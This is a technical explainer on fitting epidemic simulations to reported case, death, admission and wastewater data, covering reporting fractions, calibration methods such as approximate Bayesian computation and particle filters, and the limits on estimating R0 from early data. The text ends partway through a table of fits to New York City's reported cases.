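# Fitting epidemic simulations to reported cases and predicting later waves

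## Epidemic curves, simulations and reported cases

An epidemic curve is a graph of new cases of a disease by day or week. Epidemiologists use it to see whether an outbreak is growing and to calibrate simulations, which are computer models of how a disease spreads. To calibrate a simulation, modellers adjust settings whose values they can't look up, such as how easily the disease passes from one person to another, until the simulated curve resembles the real one. They then use the simulation to estimate figures that nobody has observed, usually how many people the disease has really infected and when the next peak will come.

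How much those figures can be trusted depends on what happens between an infection and its report, and on why epidemics rise and fall.

### From infection to report

Infections include everyone who caught the disease, with or without symptoms. Reported cases are the infections that health authorities counted. Take a resident of Toronto who caught COVID-19 in April 2020, when Ontario reserved tests for priority groups such as health workers and people sick enough for hospital. Before that infection could enter the statistics, the person had to develop symptoms, fit the testing criteria, seek care, get a test and test positive, and the result had to reach the public health office. Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, estimated the share of people who passed each step between March and May 2020. Applied to 1,000 infections,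 their average shares work out like this:

| Step | Share who pass it | Left of 1,000 infections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Develops symptoms | 83% | 834 |
| Meets the testing criteria | 43% | 362 |
| Seeks care | 37% | 132 |
| Gets a test | 70% | 92 |
| Tests positive | 79% | 73 |
| Enters the city's case count | 80% | 58 |

So the reporting fraction, the share of infections that become reported cases, was about 6%. Desta and colleagues let each share vary over its plausible range and got an average of 18 infections per reported case, with 90% of their simulated values between 12 and 29. (That ratio, the inverse of the reporting fraction, is the calibration factor.)

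The 70% in the table is partly a guess. In the survey behind it, only 17% of those who sought care said they had been tested. Desta and colleagues thought this too low for a pandemic and took 75% as the most likely value, a figure from the 2009 influenza pandemic. Using 17% in the same multiplication gives about 70 infections per reported case. The symptomatic share is also uncertain because it comes from confirmed cases, and a system that mostly tests people with symptoms will find few infected people without them.

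The losses also change over time. As Ontario widened its criteria, the number of symptomatic infections per reported case in Toronto fell from about 23 up to 12 March to about 12 after 9 April. In England that autumn the reporting fraction was far higher, at about 39%, according to the pooled estimate in *The estimated disease burden of acute COVID-19 in the Netherlands in 2020*. A constant reporting fraction lowers the curve without changing its shape, but a changing one can create or hide a rise. Eales, McCaw and Shearer (2024) wrote the whole process out as equations in *Challenges in the case-based surveillance of infectious diseases* and found that reported cases can also go up with no rise in infections. This happens when another illness with similar symptoms is circulating, because more people seek tests and some of them carry the pathogen of interest without having symptoms from it.

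Infections that are reported appear in the data only after a delay. In *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, Steinegger, Granell and colleagues (2023) assumed an average of 5.2 days from infection to symptoms for Spain's first COVID-19 wave. Spanish health authorities gave a median of 6 days from symptoms to hospital admission and 11 days from symptoms to death, with the middle half of deaths occurring 7 to 17 days after symptoms began. Spain locked down on 15 March 2020, and reported cases were still rising towards the end of the month.

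Thinning and delay fit into one line. If X(t) is the number of new infections on day t, ρ (rho) is the reporting fraction, and w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of reports that take 0, 1, 2 or more days to arrive, then

expected reports on day t = ρ × [w₀X(t) + w₁X(t−1) + w₂X(t−2) + …]

The factor ρ scales down the infection curve. The delays shift it later and spread it out, so a sharp peak in infections becomes a lower, broader peak in reports. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, show that shifting the reported curve back by the average delay corrects the timing but does not undo the spreading. They also warn that the last few days of any curve look too low because many recent infections have yet to be reported. An epidemic that is still growing can therefore appear to have peaked.

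### Why waves end and start again

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. It depends on the chance of infection per contact, the rate of contacts and how long a case stays infectious. Contact rates vary between places and periods, so R0 is not a fixed property of a germ. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, cite a review that found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203. They add that models with slightly different structures can give different values of R0 from the same data. Early estimates for the COVID-19 virus ranged from 2 to 4, and Koelle, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *The changing epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2*, attribute most of that variation to different assumptions about the time between one infection and the next.

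The effective reproduction number is the same average under current immunity, behaviour and control measures. In the simplest models, as Gostic and colleagues write it,

Rₜ = β(t) × S(t) × D

where β (beta) is the rate at which an infectious person would infect others if all of them were susceptible, S is the share of the population still susceptible, and D is the average duration of infectiousness. Infections grow while Rₜ is above 1 and shrink when it is below. A wave therefore ends when something pushes the product under 1.

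Loss of susceptible people lowers Rₜ by reducing S. If nothing else changes, Rₜ reaches 1 when the immune share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R0, which is 67% for an R0 of 3. Koelle and colleagues note that the true threshold may be much lower, because some people transmit far more than others. Even so, immunity cannot be what ended Spain's first wave, because a national antibody survey found that about 5% of the population had been infected by the end of April 2020.

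Changes in behaviour and control measures both act mainly on β, by reducing contacts or making them safer, so their effects are hard to separate. Mobile phone data show that Spaniards travelled less from 10 March, five days before the national lockdown. Steinegger and colleagues estimate that without the response before the lockdown, Spain would have had about 45,400 deaths in that wave, compared with 27,800 reported. But that response combined private caution with regional measures such as Madrid's school closures. *A realistic agent-based simulation model for COVID-19 based on a traffic simulation* (Müller, Balmer and colleagues, 2020) found that in Berlin, most of the change in behaviour came before the official ban on contacts, and that people gradually returned to normal before the government eased it.

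β also varies with the season, because of weather, school terms and time spent indoors. In an SIR model (described below) with seasonal transmission, epidemics recur at nearly the same time each year. *Shifts in seasonal timing of respiratory diseases and causes of death* simulates control measures that cut the maximum transmission rate by 30% for one season. In the simulations, that season's epidemic disappears, susceptible people accumulate, and the next epidemic comes early.

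A new wave needs Rₜ to rise back above 1. The simplest way this can happen is for people to relax their precautions after a wave that left most of them uninfected, because many can still catch the disease. They may do so without any government decision. *The complex interplay between risk tolerance and the spread of infectious diseases* adds one rule to a simple model: people take precautions when infections are high and drop them when infections fall. The model then produces several waves. The same explanation may fit the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 in Sydney. *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza* supports it largely by ruling out alternatives. Of 1,488 health workers, 814 fell ill once and only four twice, so reinfection did not cause the second wave there, and the seasonal effect on influenza is too small to have caused it.

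Waning immunity raises S again. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes its model for the 2026–27 season in *Scenario Modeling Methods*. In that model, people start with full protection against the variant they have just had, and their protection then falls to 40%, with half of that loss in about 188 days. A new variant can raise β, S or both. Koelle and colleagues report that the Alpha variant had 1.5 to 2 times the reproduction number of the strains circulating alongside it, and that Omicron was better at reinfecting people. In the Australian state of Victoria, six Omicron subvariants caused five separate, non-seasonal waves between December 2021 and January 2024, according to *Evaluating the impact of COVID‐19 vaccination strategies on infections and hospitalisations*.

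### Three kinds of model

A compartmental model divides the population into groups and tracks only their sizes. In the best known, the SIR model, S is the susceptible share, I the infectious share and R the recovered share (not to be confused with the reproduction numbers):

dS/dt = −βSI
dI/dt = βSI − γI
dR/dt = γI

Susceptible people become infected at rate βSI and infectious people recover at rate γ, so they stay infectious for 1/γ days on average and R0 is β/γ. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially at rate β − γ. Growth stops when the susceptible fraction S has fallen to γ/β, which is 1/R0. With an R0 of 2, the peak comes when half the population is still susceptible, and about 80% catch the disease before it dies out. With fixed β and γ and lasting immunity, the model produces only one wave. Modellers get further waves by letting β vary, adding variants or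 making recovered people susceptible again.

A branching process models chains of transmission without tracking the whole population. Each infected person infects a random number of others, and each of those does the same. This describes the first weeks of an outbreak well, when chance matters most. If R0 is 2 and the number each person infects follows a Poisson distribution, as it does when everyone is equally likely to transmit, about one introduction in five dies out by chance. Real transmission is often much more uneven. Koelle and colleagues report that about 10% of cases caused 80% of the spread in the first COVID-19 wave. With that much unevenness (a negative binomial distribution with dispersion parameter 0.1), nearly nine introductions in ten die out at the same R0. The chains that survive keep growing because the model doesn't include a build-up of immunity, so the modeller has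 to lower the reproduction number by hand to produce a peak.

An agent-based model follows individual people and their contacts. Müller and colleagues used a traffic simulation to build one for the Berlin region, which has about 5 million inhabitants. Each simulated person has a daily schedule of home, work, shopping, leisure and travel, derived partly from mobile phone data. Whenever an infectious person shares a space with a susceptible one, the program computes a probability of infection from the time they spend together, the size and ventilation of the room, and any masks. It then draws a random number to decide whether the susceptible person is infected. Most of the inputs came from published research. In the basic version, without restrictions, the only number left to fit was Θ (theta), which scales all the infection probabilities. Müller and colleagues set it so that simulated cases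 doubled every three days, as cases in Berlin had before any restrictions.

Branching processes and agent-based models are normally stochastic, meaning that events depend on chance. Two runs with identical settings differ because they use different random numbers. For example, an early case might go to a crowded party in one run and stay at home in another. Growth is exponential, so a small early difference can shift the whole epidemic by weeks. Once many thousands of people have caught the disease, chance largely averages out. Müller and colleagues followed common practice by plotting the average of ten runs for their unrestricted case. However, when runs peak at different times, their average has a lower and wider peak than the individual runs.

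### Matching, estimating and predicting

People use calibrated simulations to match a past peak, estimate total infections, and predict a later peak. A good match to the past peak is the easiest of these to show on a graph, but it supports the estimate and the prediction much less than it seems to.

Unless immunity has noticeably slowed the epidemic, reported cases alone cannot determine total infections, because expected reports equal infections multiplied by the reporting fraction. For example, 100,000 infections with 10% reported and 200,000 infections with 5% reported both give 10,000 reports. A simulation can match the reported curve equally well with either combination. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as an antibody survey.

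A later peak depends on why the earlier one happened, and a simulation can get the date of a peak right for the wrong reason. The review *Dynamics of global mpox epidemics, 1970–2025* describes a simulation of the 2022 Dutch mpox outbreak in which nobody changed their behaviour or got vaccinated. Simulated cases peaked around 8 July, about when real cases did, solely because the people at highest risk had already been infected. Real cases then fell faster than simulated ones, so something else also contributed to the decline. A peak caused by immunity makes a quick second wave unlikely, whereas one caused by caution leaves most people susceptible.

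In the spring of 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research institute in Seattle, made widely reported projections with statistical models that did not represent transmission. Those made in April and May showed little virus circulating by the middle of the year. Models that did represent transmission projected a slowdown under restrictions and a resurgence once those eased, which is closer to what happened. Koelle and colleagues accept that purely statistical models can predict well over short periods. Even for a model with the right mechanism, data from the first wave contain no information about a variant that does not exist yet.

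Epidemiologists distinguish forecasts from scenario projections. A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, and Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, require its probabilities to account for all the uncertainty about behaviour, policy and the virus. That uncertainty becomes very large beyond a few weeks, so forecasters usually keep to short horizons. A scenario projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions. For 2026–27, CDC ran its COVID-19 model twice, once with no new variant that substantially escapes immunity and once with a moderately immune-evading variant arriving between mid-September and mid-December. According to Runge and colleagues, a set of scenarios can become a forecast if it covers the main uncertainties and each scenario has a probability. CDC's two scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they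 don't show which outcome is more likely.

Forecasts and scenario projections also have to be judged differently. A forecast did badly if it gave almost no chance to what then happened, whatever the reason. A scenario projection can miss because the model was poor or because the scenario's assumptions did not come true, so anyone scoring it has to check the assumptions first. The U.S. COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has collected projections from many teams since December 2020. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* found that the Hub's scenarios held for only 22 weeks on average before an unforeseen variant or another change made their assumptions wrong.

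## How a simulation is fitted to reported data

Forecasts and scenario projections both start from a simulation that matches the epidemic so far. *Calibration of individual-based models to epidemiological data* (Hazelbag, Dushoff and colleagues, 2020) lists what a formal calibration needs: target data for the simulation to reproduce, a strategy for searching through parameter values, a measure of the mismatch between output and data, a criterion for accepting runs, and a rule for when to stop. Before calibrating, modellers have to decide which parameters to fit and how to convert simulated infections into quantities they can compare with the data.

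In practice, fitting is often less rigorous. Hazelbag and colleagues reviewed 84 studies that used agent-based models of HIV, tuberculosis or malaria. Only 40 combined a numerical measure of mismatch with a search algorithm. In 12 others the modellers adjusted parameters informally, and in the remaining 32 the reviewers could not tell how the search worked. The reviewers concluded that calibration "remains more of an art than a science". *Calibration of transmission-dynamic infectious disease models* (Dankwa, Cavalli and colleagues, 2025) covers 419 more recent models of the same diseases, most of them compartmental. Dankwa, Cavalli and colleagues found no clear measure of mismatch for 45% of the models, and only 20% came with accessible code.

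### Fixed and free parameters

Modellers usually take most parameters from published research and fit only the rest. A recent example is the model of Munich's first COVID-19 wave that Bicker, Tomza and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled epidemiological and wastewater modeling at the urban scale*, built with about 1.5 million simulated residents. The length of each stage of the disease came from the literature. Google's mobility reports for Bavaria supplied the share of workplaces to close during lockdown, 37%. That left four numbers that Bicker and colleagues could not take from the literature with confidence:

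| Free parameter | Range allowed | How well the data pinned it down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of transmission, for all infectious people | 0 to 10 | Tightly |
| Factor that multiplies this scale once people wear masks and keep their distance | 0 to 1 | Tightly |
| Day on which that factor takes effect | Day 1 to day 49 | Tightly |
| Share of residents infected but not yet infectious on 2 March 2020 | 0 to 0.013% | Loosely |

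Before the fit, every value within a range was treated as equally likely. A starting assumption like this is called a prior. The range in the last row allows at most about 200 people. Bicker and colleagues started the simulation with about 105 people already infectious and reasoned that, because the incubation period is short, at most about twice that many could be infected but not yet infectious. If a range excludes the true value, the simulation may still match the data because other parameters can compensate. One warning sign is that the accepted values cluster at the edge of the range.

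Free parameters also absorb errors and omissions in the fixed part of the model. Müller and colleagues had to retune the transmission parameter of their Berlin model every time they added something, such as masks or infections from abroad. Modellers therefore can't safely copy a fitted transmission parameter from one model into another.

### Comparing infections with reports

A simulation produces infections, but the data are usually reports, so an observation model converts infections into reports. For reported cases, this model can be the formula from the previous section, which multiplies infections by the reporting fraction and spreads the result over the reporting delay. For deaths, the infection fatality ratio (the share of infections that end in death) replaces the reporting fraction, and the delays are longer.

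Many methods also require an assumption about how far reports scatter around the expected number. Under a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so if a simulation predicts 100 reports, the standard deviation is 10. Real counts usually scatter more, because cases come in clusters and laboratories report in batches. Modellers often use a negative binomial distribution instead, with variance μ + μ²/k, where μ is the expected number and a smaller k means more scatter. With μ = 100 and k = 10, the standard deviation is about 33. A day with 130 reports is then within one standard deviation of the expected number, whereas under the Poisson distribution it is three standard deviations away and would pull the fit strongly towards it.

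Some modellers build reporting into the simulator. Agrawal, Bhandari and colleagues (2020) did this for Bengaluru and Mumbai in *City-Scale Agent-Based Simulators for the Study of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*. Their program traces and tests some of the contacts of each simulated case, and they set the fractions tested so that the simulated number of reported cases and share of positive tests match the real figures.

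Other modellers correct the data first and then compare simulated infections with estimated infections. Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Calibration of Agent-based Epidemiological Models with Neural Network Surrogates*, worked with EpiCast, an agent-based model of American cities. They assumed three infections for every reported case when they set the starting number of infections. Bicker and colleagues fitted the Munich model to a published estimate of how many residents were infected at a time, which combined reported cases with antibody surveys. They acknowledge that this estimate may be biased. Correcting the data first is simpler, but the fit then treats an estimate as if it were a count. The fit also ignores uncertainty in the correction unless the modellers repeat the calibration with other plausible values.

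The measure of mismatch decides which parts of the curve matter most. In Munich it was the ordinary Euclidean distance,

D = √[(s₁ − y₁)² + (s₂ − y₂)² + … + (s₈ − y₈)²]

where s is the simulated and y the estimated average number of infected people in each of eight weeks. Large weeks dominate this sum. An error of 10% in a week with 5,000 infected people adds 2,500 times as much to it as an error of 10% in a week with 100. The fit therefore concentrates on the peak, which may be one reason why the data said so little about infections at the start. Comparing logarithms instead would give equal percentage errors equal weight. Modellers can also weight the data explicitly, but this leaves room for convenient choices: in one of the studies that Hazelbag and colleagues reviewed, the modellers had reduced the weight of particular data to improve the fit.

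### Searching by hand, by grid or by rule

The simplest way to search for parameter values is to change one by hand, run the simulation, look at the graph and try again. Hazelbag and colleagues accept that this can match the data as well as an algorithm does and that it teaches modellers how their model behaves. But nobody else can repeat the search, and it usually ends with a single set of values. Some modellers turned to it after an algorithm had failed to converge. A likely reason is that many combinations of values fit about equally well, and picking one by hand hides this.

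Some modellers still tune parameters by hand. *Global impact and cost-effectiveness of tuberculosis interventions* describes combining an automated search with manual fitting, then drawing 500 parameter sets at random from at least 25,000 that agreed with all the targets. Using many sets shows the uncertainty in the parameters. Hazelbag and colleagues would still class the calibration as informal, because a single manual step makes the whole process impossible to reproduce.

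A grid search tries every combination of a few values per parameter. With ten values each, four parameters need 10,000 runs and six need a million. One EpiCast run took about three minutes on 64 processor cores, so a grid over its six parameters would have taken 3.2 million core hours.

Agrawal and colleagues used a formula to decide each change. Their simulators have about 12 million people per city and separate contact rates for homes, workplaces and communities. At each step n they ran a smaller city of a million people six times without any restrictions. They averaged m(n), the slope of the logarithm of cumulative deaths during early growth, and Λ(n), the share of infections that happened in each kind of place. Then they updated the rates. For homes (h), the published rule is

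βₕ(n+1) = [βₕ(n) − Λₕ(n)/(n+3)] × exp(m* − m(n))

where m* is the slope in the real data. If simulated deaths grow too slowly, the exponential factor is above 1 and all the contact rates go up. Agrawal and colleagues kept this factor between 2/3 and 3/2 to prevent large jumps. The subtraction is there to balance the three kinds of place, in steps that shrink as n grows. As printed, however, it would go on lowering every rate after the slopes matched. Presumably Λₕ(n) should be the excess over its target, which was one third of infections for each kind of place. The search stopped when the slope and all three shares were within 0.01 of their targets. Finally, Agrawal and colleagues measured the delay between the simulated and real death curves and used it to set the calendar.

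Neither city had enough deaths before the lockdown took effect to set a target slope, so the slope came from deaths across India, which totalled 199 by 10 April 2020. The example given is 0.1803 per day, at which deaths double every 3.8 days. Slopes of 0.171 and 0.190 would both be within the tolerance, but after 30 days of unrestricted growth their death counts would differ by a factor of 1.8. The equal split between homes, workplaces and communities was an assumption that cannot be checked against death counts.

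The death data determined a growth rate and a date. The rest of the curve depended on assumptions about how far lockdown reduced contacts, how well masks worked and how many people complied (60 to 70% in Bengaluru). Up to the end of July, the Mumbai simulator matched daily deaths closely but produced too many cases, though they grew at the right rate. The Bengaluru simulator roughly matched reported cases at first, but in late July it produced too few cases and too many deaths. The paper appeared in August, after these data, so the comparison does not show what the simulators would have predicted in April. Agrawal and colleagues warn that they had too many free parameters and might have overfitted. They also had not measured how much the results varied between runs.

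### Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is the most common formal method for fitting agent-based models. In Dankwa and colleagues' review, 34 agent-based models were fitted with one of the four leading methods, and 17 of those used ABC. The computer draws a value for each free parameter from its range, runs the simulation once, and keeps the values if the distance between the simulation's output and the data is below a chosen tolerance. After many repetitions, the kept values approximate the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each combination of values is given the data.

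Suppose a town reports 10, 20, 40 and 80 cases in four successive weeks. The free parameters of an invented simulation are the number of cases expected in week 1 and the factor by which cases grow each week. With a tolerance of 15, five runs might turn out like this:

| Run | Expected in week 1 | Growth factor | Simulated reports | Distance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2.0 | 11, 19, 43, 74 | 6.9 | Accepted |
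| B | 10 | 2.0 | 6, 9, 17, 38 | 49.3 | Rejected |
| C | 12 | 1.8 | 13, 22, 37, 70 | 11.0 | Accepted |
| D | 20 | 1.5 | 21, 29, 46, 66 | 20.8 | Rejected |
| E | 4 | 3.0 | 4, 13, 35, 110 | 31.8 | Rejected |

Runs A and B have the same parameters and differ only by chance. These chance differences matter less over thousands of draws, because good parameter combinations pass more often than bad ones. They matter a great deal if a modeller keeps only the best run, which may be a lucky run of a poor combination.

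Using only the best run also understates the uncertainty about the next week. The expected number of cases in week 5 is 160 with the parameters of run A and 126 with those of run C, which fits almost as well. Raising the tolerance to 25 would include run D, whose parameters give 101. A lower tolerance approximates the posterior distribution better but requires discarding more runs.

Most parameter sets drawn from wide ranges are rejected, so modellers often use ABC with sequential Monte Carlo, which works in generations. Each new generation slightly changes the parameter sets accepted in the previous one and applies a stricter tolerance. Weights correct for the new sets not being drawn directly from the prior.

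Bicker and colleagues fitted the Munich model to data from the eight weeks from 2 March to 26 April 2020, collecting 300 accepted runs per generation. To decide when to stop, they ran each accepted parameter set again with new random numbers. By the ninth generation these new runs had stopped getting closer to the data, which meant further improvement among the accepted runs was mostly due to chance. Reaching that point took about 20,000 simulations and 500 hours on a high-performance computing cluster.

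The accepted runs reproduced the timing and height of the peak. They also stayed close to the estimates for weeks 9 to 13, which Bicker and colleagues had held back from the fit. This was an easy test, because infections were already falling and the simulation included no further changes in restrictions during those weeks, so the runs only had to continue the decline. Bicker and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated neighbourhood of 884 people whose true parameters they knew. They recovered the three transmission parameters but not the initial number of infections, in line with the result for the whole city.

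### Likelihood and particle filters

ABC needs a distance and a tolerance, and both are somewhat arbitrary. The alternative is to calculate the likelihood, the probability of the actual data given a set of parameter values. This is difficult in a stochastic simulation because a huge number of infection histories could have led to the same reports, and the calculation has to cover all of them.

A particle filter estimates the answer by running many copies of the simulation side by side. The copies, or particles, share the same parameters but use different random numbers. When they reach the first week with data, the observation model gives the probability of the actual report under each copy's infections. The average of these probabilities is the estimated likelihood for that week. The computer then duplicates copies that made the report probable, drops those that made it improbable, and runs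 the new collection on to the next week. For N copies, the likelihood of the whole series is approximately the product of the weekly averages:

L(θ) ≈ ∏ₜ [(1/N) Σᵢ p(yₜ | xₜ,ᵢ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters, yₜ for the report in week t and xₜ,ᵢ for the state of copy i in that week. A search algorithm such as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) then proposes slightly different parameter values, repeats the procedure, and moves to the new values with a probability that depends on how their likelihood and prior compare with those of the current values.

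The filter works well when a run drifts from the data by chance. In the invented example, run B fell behind in the first week and never recovered. A filter would probably have replaced it with a copy of a run closer to the data. The surviving copies also describe the epidemic's present state, so modellers can run them forward to make a forecast.

The drawback is computing time. Running 1,000 copies for each of 10,000 proposed parameter sets takes 10 million runs, which would last 28 years at the pace of the Munich calibration. Particle filters are therefore more practical for branching processes and stochastic compartmental models, which run in a fraction of a second. They are uncommon even there. Dankwa and colleagues found them in 11 of their 419 models. A compartmental model without randomness doesn't need a filter, because each parameter set produces only one curve and the likelihood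 can be calculated directly from the observation model.

### Fast substitutes for the simulator

According to *DEpiABS* (2026), which presents an agent-based simulator designed for faster fitting, many modellers skip formal calibration because it takes too much computation. One way to reduce the computation is to run the slow simulator a limited number of times and train a fast statistical model, called an emulator or surrogate, to predict the simulator's output from its parameters. The emulator then replaces the simulator in the search for parameters that fit the reported data.

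History matching uses an emulator to rule values out. For each candidate set of parameters θ, modellers calculate an implausibility score,

I(θ) = |z − E(θ)| / √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

where z is the observed value, E(θ) is the emulator's prediction, and the three variances describe the emulator's error, the error in the data and the simulator's own imperfection. Suppose a region had 500 hospital admissions, the emulator predicts 620, and the three standard deviations are 30, 25 and 40. The score is then 2.1. The usual cut-off is 3, so these parameters stay in. Modellers next run the real simulator within the region that is left, train a better emulator there and repeat. If nothing is left, the simulator cannot reproduce the data with any values in the chosen ranges, or someone has underestimated one of the errors.

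In an early example of a neural network as the surrogate, Anirudh and colleagues trained one on runs of the EpiCast simulation. Three of EpiCast's parameters could differ between cities: the initial number of infections, the share of people already in quarantine or hospital, and compliance with local rules. The other three described the virus: its transmission probability, the share of infections without symptoms, and relative infectiousness. The team ran EpiCast 500 times for each of 15 metropolitan areas, simulating four weeks from 22 June 2020. The 7,500 runs took about 40,000 core hours. They trained the network on ten areas and tested it on the other five, where its error was often below 0.1% of the population, or 1,000 people in a city of a million.

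With the surrogate network, Anirudh and colleagues could test about 200,000 parameter sets and keep those that best matched the data. They also tried gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the mismatch. They tested the methods on curves generated by EpiCast, so the true parameters were known. After 25 days of data, the average error in the transmission probability was 0.021 when they kept the closest sets and 0.029 with plain gradient descent. It fell to 0.014 when they kept the search near the parameter combinations used in training and required the virus parameters to agree across cities. Without such limits, a search can reach combinations that were rare in the training data, where the network's predictions are poor.

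These results show that the method can recover EpiCast's parameters from EpiCast's own curves, but not how well EpiCast matched a real city. They also could not test the assumed calibration factor of 3, because both the training and the test curves were based on it. Anirudh and colleagues report that the exact factor made little difference in separate experiments.

A newer method, neural posterior estimation, trains a network to take an epidemic curve and return a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. Most of the computing happens before anyone enters the real data, so the trained network can process a new curve almost at once, which is useful when modellers have to update a fit every week. *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (2026) compares this method with MCMC on a compartmental model of German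 intensive-care occupancy. It compares the estimated parameters as well as the predictions, because a network can predict the curve well and still give the wrong distribution over the parameters. *MEmilio* (2026) describes the software behind the Munich model, which modellers can now connect to either ABC or neural posterior estimation without rewriting the simulator.

Every substitute for an agent-based model has drawbacks. *Differentiable Agent-based Epidemiology* (Chopra, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) notes that a compartmental model cannot reproduce the randomness of an agent-based one and has fewer parameters to adjust. Neural networks follow the simulator more closely, but according to *DEpiABS*, they no longer show the mechanism by which a parameter affects the result.

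### Gradients from the simulator itself

To use gradient descent, modellers need to know how the mismatch would change if each parameter changed slightly. They can estimate this by changing one parameter at a time, but that takes at least one extra run per parameter, and random differences between runs can hide the effect. Automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks, calculates all these rates of change from a single run.

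Agent-based models get in the way because they are full of yes-or-no events. If a person's infection probability rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the outcome of a particular random draw usually stays the same, so the calculated slope is zero. Chopra and colleagues replaced the draw with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax. For an infection with probability q it can be written as

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ln(q/(1−q)) + ε]/τ))

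where ε is random noise (from a logistic distribution) and τ is a setting called the temperature. At a very low temperature, x is almost exactly 1 with probability q and almost exactly 0 otherwise, like the original draw. At a higher temperature x changes smoothly with q, which gives a usable slope, but some people in the calculation are then partly infected.

The GradABM simulator stores the population as large arrays, so it can simulate millions of people in seconds on ordinary hardware. A neural network outputs the simulation's parameters, including a reproduction number that varies over time. GradABM uses these to calculate cumulative deaths, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between simulated and reported deaths.

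Earlier work of this kind gave only one best value for each parameter, as *Bayesian calibration of differentiable agent-based models* (2023) notes. In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues instead fit a whole distribution. They adjust it to reduce the average mismatch with the data, with a penalty for moving far from the prior. In tests on three models, including an agent-based SIR model, this was more efficient than the same approach without gradients. But they found that the gradients can become unreliable when a model behaves very differently from its average-based approximation. This might happen when an outbreak depends on a few chance events.

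### Cases, deaths, admissions or wastewater

Reported cases are plentiful and arrive fairly early, but they depend on how much testing is done. The Bengaluru simulator assumed that testing stayed constant, but the city tested far more people from mid-July. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that this is why a one-week lockdown reduced cases in the simulation but not in the reports. If they had refitted the model to those reports without changing the assumption of constant testing, the fit would have attributed the extra cases to more transmission.

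Reported deaths depend less on testing than reported cases do, but they are fewer and come later. Fitting to deaths also makes the estimated size of the epidemic depend on the assumed infection fatality ratio. If the true ratio is half the assumed one, a simulation that matches the deaths exactly will contain half the real number of infections.

In *Reducing societal impacts of SARS-CoV-2 interventions through subnational implementation*, Dekker, Coffeng and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of the first wave in the Netherlands to national hospital admissions, which they considered the most reliable data available. Each agent in the model stands for about 100 residents. They fitted four transmission parameters, one for each phase of restrictions. In 40 runs, admissions initially doubled every 4.6 days, compared with 4.61 in the data. This close match is not surprising, since each parameter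 could set the growth rate in its own phase. The simulated epidemic also spread from south to north roughly as the real one did. This is more informative, although placing the first infections mainly in the south made this pattern more likely.

Wastewater is an attractive target for fitting because it contains virus from people who never get tested. In Munich, however, researchers did not start sampling until mid-April 2020, when they could detect the virus only occasionally. Bicker and colleagues therefore used the measurements only after the main fit, to set the amount of virus that reaches the sewers. Because they chose this amount to match the measured concentrations, they could not also use those concentrations to estimate how many people were infected.

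Their simulations also show how calibrating to wastewater data could get the timing wrong. When people started wearing masks and keeping their distance, new infections fell, but those already infected went on shedding virus into the sewers, so the number of infected people peaked before the virus level in wastewater. In an earlier study by the same group, wastewater had led by one or two days. A modeller who relied on that lead would have placed Munich's peak several days too late.

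## What early data can and cannot determine

During exponential growth, very different epidemics can produce the same reports, so no fitting method can distinguish them. A better search algorithm or a cleaner data source helps only if the data contain enough information to tell the epidemics apart. The SIR model is simple enough to show which quantities can be determined from early reports and how much the others affect later peaks.

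### Growth rate and reproduction number

An SIR epidemic starts by growing at rate r = β − γ, the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Adding the same amount to both leaves r unchanged, so the early curve fixes only their difference. The reproduction number depends on their ratio:

R0 = β/γ = 1 + r/γ

Suppose infections double every 3.5 days, so that r is 0.2 per day. R0 then depends entirely on how long people stay infectious:

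| Average infectious period (1/γ) | R0 | Infected by the end if nothing changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 days | 1.5 | 58% |
| 5 days | 2 | 80% |
| 10 days | 3 | 94% |

The estimate of R0 also depends on the model. If people first spend an average of three days infected but not yet infectious, R0 in the middle row becomes (1 + 0.2 × 3) × (1 + 0.2 × 5) = 3.2. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) notes that modellers need the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes, to turn a growth rate into a reproduction number. Case counts alone do not provide this interval.

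In principle, a longer record separates β from γ, because the curve bends as susceptible people run out. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) tested this by simulating an epidemic in a population of 10 million with an R0 of 3, adding random noise to the daily infections up to about the peak, and fitting the model to 1,000 noisy versions. The estimates of β − γ were nearly identical, but those of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. The noise was heavy, larger than the true daily count until about day 85, but the fits started from the correct number of initial infections, which nobody knows in a real outbreak.

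Melikechi and colleagues also fitted New York City's reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020. They could not estimate the reporting fraction together with transmission, so they tried a series of assumed values:

| Assumed reporting fraction | Fitted β | Fitted γ | β − γ | R0 | Implied infectious period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 19.69 | 19.03 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 1.3 hours |
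| 5% | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 5.7 hours |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 1.39 | 15 hours |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 3.58 | 4.2 days |

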